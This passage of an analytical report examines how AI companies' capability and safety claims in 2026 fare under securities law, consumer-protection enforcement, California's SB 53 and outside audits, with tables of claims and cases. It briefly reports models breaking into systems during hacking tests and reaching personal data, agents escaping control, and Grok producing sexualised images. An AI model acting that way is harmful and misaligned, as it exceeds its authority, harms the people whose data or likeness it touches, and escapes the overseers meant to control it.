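| Unit distance and ten more results (OpenAI, May and August 2026) | Yes; the ten have Lean proofs | Yes, for the three famous Erdős problems | Produced the arguments | No known error |
| Enzyme system (Anthropic, September 2026) | Function unknown; not yet reviewed | Disputed | Searched the data; help from the Copenhagen team's findings is possible | Not by 7 October |
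| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September 2026) | Yes, with an outside force | Yes, building on earlier methods | Found the proof, with people directing the search | Little to correct |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October 2026) | About 42% have Lean proofs; three withdrawn | Mostly unchecked | Unclear, because the prompts are secret | In part; 14 revised |

The claims that have held up best are machine-checked solutions to problems that specialists had already tried hard to solve. The Lean proof shows that the result is correct. Specialists who had worked on the problem would probably have known of any published solution, whereas solutions to the obscure problems of 2025 had been published unnoticed.

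Claims about how independently an AI worked are the hardest to check, because the company holds the prompts, the agents' records and the training data. In both the enzyme and Navier–Stokes disputes, outside scientists had used the company's product for the work in question. Publishing the full records would help, but it would not show whether earlier conversations had influenced the model during training.

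Success in mathematics is also weak evidence that AI will make discoveries at the same pace elsewhere. An agent can test a thousand proofs and discard the failures with little effort, but a biologist has to test each promising enzyme in the laboratory. AI research is somewhere in between, because agents can run experiments by themselves but judged the results badly in the outside tests described earlier. An investor who takes the Navier–Stokes proof as a sign that OpenAI's models will soon be able to run its research is assuming that they will learn to judge results well.

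## What legal liability and outside audit do to the claims

A wrong benchmark score in a share prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars, while the same score in a launch post may cost it nothing. Calling a model "our best yet" is legally safe almost anywhere. Company lawyers edit with these differences in mind, so the wording of a claim partly reflects the law that applies to it.

### Facts, praise, opinions and forecasts

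Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement of a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors and the banks that run the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so the banks' lawyers usually ask the company for evidence behind each factual claim. Anthropic probably had to show these lawyers records supporting its statement that code per engineer had risen more than 45-fold.

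Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share. If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the shares fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion across all 1.127 billion shares. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could also claim only $23, because damages can't be based on a price above the offer price. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

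Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, applies to any statement connected with buying or selling securities, including statements in private fundraising, interviews and launch posts that reach investors. It requires much more proof than a claim over a prospectus. Investors must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. If an engineer misreads a spreadsheet and the company publishes a score that is too high, investors could sue over the score in a prospectus but would probably lose a suit over the same score in a launch post. Companies also face less legal risk for leaving information out of statements other than a prospectus. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not break Rule 10b-5 by saying nothing, unless the omission makes something it did say misleading.

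Courts do not hold companies liable for vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2023 a federal court in Ohio let investors sue the lender Upstart over statements that its AI model judged borrowers better than traditional credit scores, but dismissed claims about vaguer praise. A company therefore takes less legal risk by writing of its "leadership position" than by claiming a lead of 4 points on a named test, although readers can check only the second claim.

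An opinion can be misleading even if the speaker believes it. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company is liable under Section 11 if it does not hold the opinion it states, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Most statements about whether a model is safe are opinions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, but cannot guarantee it will identify every capability it ought to restrict. Disclosing that limit protects Anthropic's opinions about safety. Its later warning that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration similarly protected its opinion that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

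Since 1995, a listed company has generally not been liable to private investors for a forecast that turns out wrong if the company included meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so companies going public rely on an older court doctrine, under which specific warnings in a prospectus can keep its optimistic forecasts from being misleading.

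| Kind of statement | Example | What investors must show to win | Effect on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in a prospectus | Code per engineer is more than 45 times its 2024 level | It was false or misleading, and material | The company counts something it can document |
| Fact in a launch post | 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier | The speaker knew it was false or was reckless | Less checking before publication |
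| Vague praise | A "leadership position" | They will usually lose | Praise stays general |
| Opinion | No existing model has crossed the threshold | The company did not believe it, or hid important facts about its basis | The company adds its doubts |
| Forecast in a first prospectus | AI "will rapidly transform every sector" | It was misleading despite the warnings around it | More warnings |
| Forecast by a listed company | A date for an automated AI researcher | The speaker knew it was false, and the warnings were inadequate | Bolder forecasts with standard warnings |

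OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would fall under one of the last two rows before the company's listing and the other afterward. If OpenAI repeated the target in its prospectus, the 1995 protection would not apply. After the listing, the company could repeat it to investors with much less risk. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic can already make such statements with that lower risk because their shares are listed.

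Anthropic's brief June notice followed Rule 135, part of the SEC's "gun-jumping" rules. These rules aim to stop a company from stirring up demand before investors can read the full registration statement, and the SEC has examined interviews and leaked messages in earlier offerings, including Google's and Groupon's, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026). But another rule lets a company keep publishing the factual business information it normally gives customers, so Anthropic could continue releasing models and benchmark tables throughout the review.

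### Why the list of warnings is so long

SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. A 1 per cent chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of $11 billion, which investors would want to know about, so even a very unlikely catastrophe can be a risk the company has to discuss.

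Adding a warning costs almost nothing. Suppose that one more risk costs the company $100,000 in lawyers' time and lost appeal, and that leaving it out would bring $26 billion of claims if the harm occurred. The company should then include the warning whenever the chance of harm is above

$100,000 / $26 billion = about 1 in 260,000.

A company will include the warning whether it thinks the chance of the outcome is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, so a reader cannot tell from the warning how likely the company thinks the outcome is. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that listing an outcome does not necessarily mean that the company expects it.

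The threat of lawsuits over a disaster does not explain the prospectus's warning about human extinction, since no investors would survive to sue. A better explanation is that executives had already discussed the risk in public. Amodei, for example, had estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity. If Anthropic had left the warning out and a smaller disaster had then hurt the share price, investors could have quoted his essays and interviews to show that the company knew of the danger.

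*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words over 93 pages, compared with about 15,600 in the filing for Meta's 2012 offering. Much of this 4.5-to-1 difference probably comes from how lawyers now write these sections and from the age of the Meta filing, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its product is. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no comparable risk of human extinction to explain, has 50,400 words of risk factors in the same comparison, more than three times as many as Meta.

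Most of the listed risks are ordinary business problems. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could put other agreements into default. The company admitted that it had underestimated its computing needs. A shareholder is much more likely to lose money from one of these problems than from a rogue AI.

Warnings about harms that have already happened are more informative, because a company cannot safely describe such harms as only possible. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a risk factor that presented the misuse of users' data as hypothetical when Facebook allegedly knew it had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024, which left the ruling standing.

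Anthropic's prospectus contains several such admissions, including that its own models broke into systems during hacking tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

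SpaceX made a similar disclosure about Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people for users. It told investors in a filing that it could lose access to certain markets because of inquiries into its AI products, and that this had "occurred in the past", Reuters reports. The filing mentioned allegations that people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children. In January, Musk had said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Both statements can be true, since the filing refers to allegations and Musk spoke of what he knew, but lawyers were responsible for omissions only in the filing.

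### The case that the filing plays danger down

Critics who read the prospectus closely thought it too mild. Mowshowitz noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and complained that it does so only "in the passive voice". The Greek news site Newsbeast, drawing on Politico, reports that Anthropic attributed the warning about threats to humanity to researchers and policymakers. That wording carries little legal risk, because researchers have given such warnings whether or not Anthropic agrees with them. It is also strange, because Anthropic's chief executive is one of the best-known people giving them.

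Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes only as possible costs to Anthropic. He finds one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing skills. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. He has a stake in the proposal because he runs a register of AI harms that such a statement would draw on.

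Securities law explains most of what Chakravorti found. The rule on risk factors covers what could hurt the investment, so a harm to outsiders belongs there only if it might reach shareholders through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Before the filing, the website The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk as a risk to shareholders. Delaware law does require a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results.

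The law explains the tone less well. Anthropic could have stated its own view of the danger and given its reasons, as Amodei has done elsewhere. One reason for restraint appears in the filing, where Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Mowshowitz suspects another, that the company wanted to look normal to fund managers. Neither the length of the list nor its mild wording is a good guide to how likely Anthropic considers a catastrophe.

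### What regulators and courts have punished

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for companies overstating their use of AI, or their AI's abilities, to attract investors or customers. The SEC brought its first cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had not used AI in the ways they told clients. They settled for a combined $400,000 in penalties, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). Later cases involved more specific claims.

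| Company and authority | What it claimed | What the authority alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, with no fine |
| Nate (SEC and Justice Department, 2025) | AI completed online purchases for users | Workers made the purchases by hand | Founder charged with fraud |
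| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace human ones | It never tested whether its answers matched a lawyer's | $193,000 settlement |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy was 53% on general text | Order to back its claims with evidence |
| GenesisAI (SEC, 2026) | Customers were waiting to join its marketplace for AI models | The waiting list did not exist | Injunction; former chief executive pays a $50,000 penalty and returns $50,000 plus interest |
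| Cryptoaiml (SEC, 2026) | Its AI trading signals were 98% accurate | It had no real trading platform | Pending |

The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In the third, the SEC alleges that TSAI Pro rented out trading bots that did not exist. Most of these defendants had made up a product or hidden the people behind it. Presto and Workado are closer to the frontier companies, since each had a working product and overstated its performance. Presto's case would be a useful precedent if a frontier company exaggerated the share of tasks its agents finish without help.

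The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has an easier case to make than an investor does, because it doesn't have to prove intent and it expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. But for a first offence it can often only order a company to stop and fine it if it disobeys, which does little to deter a company that has already won its customers.

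Shareholders bring more cases than regulators. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, counted seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Legal 500 reports that the annual number has risen every year and continued to rise in 2026. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that investors sued Tempus, a medical data company, in June 2025, alleging that it had overstated its AI abilities and the value of its contracts. Many such suits are filed because the share price has fallen, so the count reflects investors' losses as well as deception.

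None of these cases concerned what a frontier company's own model could do. The closest is a 2025 suit in which shareholders allege that Apple misled investors about how soon advanced AI features would reach its assistant Siri. That suit is about a delivery date, and Apple is not a leading developer of frontier models.

Frontier companies' claims carry less legal risk than the ones regulators have punished, because their models exist and their benchmark scores usually come from real tests, run under favourable conditions. An investor who sued over o3's 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath would have to show that OpenAI's test harness and choice of problems made the figure misleading, even though OpenAI had also published a lower score. Private companies also have few shareholders who could sue, and until June 2026 xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were all private.

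The SEC may now be more interested in AI companies' finances than in their models. Reuters' *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October, four days after Anthropic filed publicly, that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He named no company. Investors were worried about circular deals, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Gesmer Updegrove and National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) both predict that attention will shift from exaggerated claims about AI to this kind of deal. Three weeks after Woodcock spoke, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD bought shares in Anthropic's private placement.

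SEC staff said in 2024 that companies should have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that this guidance created no new obligations. The SEC's overall enforcement has declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency brought 348 actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, although its leaders say they do not measure success by case counts.

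The FTC inquiry is the most likely to examine a frontier company's advertising. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported it at the end of September, and in October the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas cover safety incidents and safeguards but also some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies on an unnamed source quoted by Axios. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer law the day before. Engadget groups that suit with cases about safety, and the FTC inquiry, which was prompted by escaped agents, may never examine benchmark scores.

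### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies directly to safety warnings by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The largest developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.

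Under the law, a company that knowingly invented a danger to make its model look powerful would break the same rule as one that hid a real danger. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most warnings about an uncertain future. The rule does not cover ordinary capability claims, such as a score on a programming test.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about six and a half minutes at its October revenue rate. The damage to its reputation, or an investor suit that relied on the state's findings, would probably cost it far more.

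In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" capability for hacking, and the group argued that the company's own framework then required safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Its defence therefore depended on the claim that the model was less capable than critics thought. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can word them loosely enough to make such charges hard to prove.

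### What SEC staff asked

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that the SEC has not judged its accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff can still ask a company to substantiate its business claims before the sale. Their letters stay confidential until at least 20 days after an offering, so buyers cannot read them when deciding whether to invest.

The SEC released its letters to SpaceX on 13 July 2026, 31 days after the company's shares began trading. National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX* (2026) reports that the first letter contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a Deloitte survey. SpaceX's unusual complexity may explain the number. The subjects the article lists include operating metrics, risk factors, shareholder rights and tax, but not what xAI's models can do. SpaceX persuaded the staff to let it keep reporting its AI business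 as a single segment, which gives investors less detail about how Grok is doing.

If the SEC takes as long to release Anthropic's letters, they will appear in the second half of December. Until then, outsiders can only compare drafts. National Law Review (2026) found that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five amendments and the first public filing. In the November amendment, Anthropic filled in the table, which totaled $895.4 billion, and separately estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without fixed commitments. The company may have been finishing its accounts, or SEC staff may have pressed it for the figures.

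The filing also defines annualized revenue exactly. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. An investor can apply the same formula every quarter. No accounting standard defines "code per engineer" or the share of research that an AI "leads", so a company can change how it measures them without making a false statement.

### Evaluators and auditors

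During eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR saw scores for unreleased models and records of how staff use AI. Outside evaluators could get similar access if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their September pledge to host them. METR also checked Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. An auditor who only compared the company's conduct with its rules would have had no reason to check that capability claim.

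The value of the pledge depends on its terms. Evaluators who need the company's permission to publish cannot warn investors without it. A company can also choose evaluators it expects to be sympathetic, or end the arrangement after a bad report. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to host evaluators. That would make the promise harder to drop quietly, because shareholders could ask what had changed. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so its promise lacks that backing.

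The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but commits them to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, such as who must approve a release. Such an audit could reveal a skipped safety test, but not whether a launch post overstated the model's programming ability.

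State laws also concentrate on safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Illinois will require audits from 2028, by which time investors will have traded Anthropic's shares for more than a year on the company's own figures. If the Illinois auditors check companies against their safety frameworks, they will have to examine a model's capabilities wherever a threshold depends on them, and check whether the model really fell short of it. Companies have the most reason to get that judgement wrong in their own favour.

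AB 1405, introduced in California in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register can help a customer avoid a bad auditor, but it has no information about any model. It also cannot give AI auditors a settled standard for what they measure, which financial auditors already have. Two accountants who examine the same sales records should reach nearly the same revenue, whereas METR's reasonable analyses of the same benchmark data gave estimates of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9.
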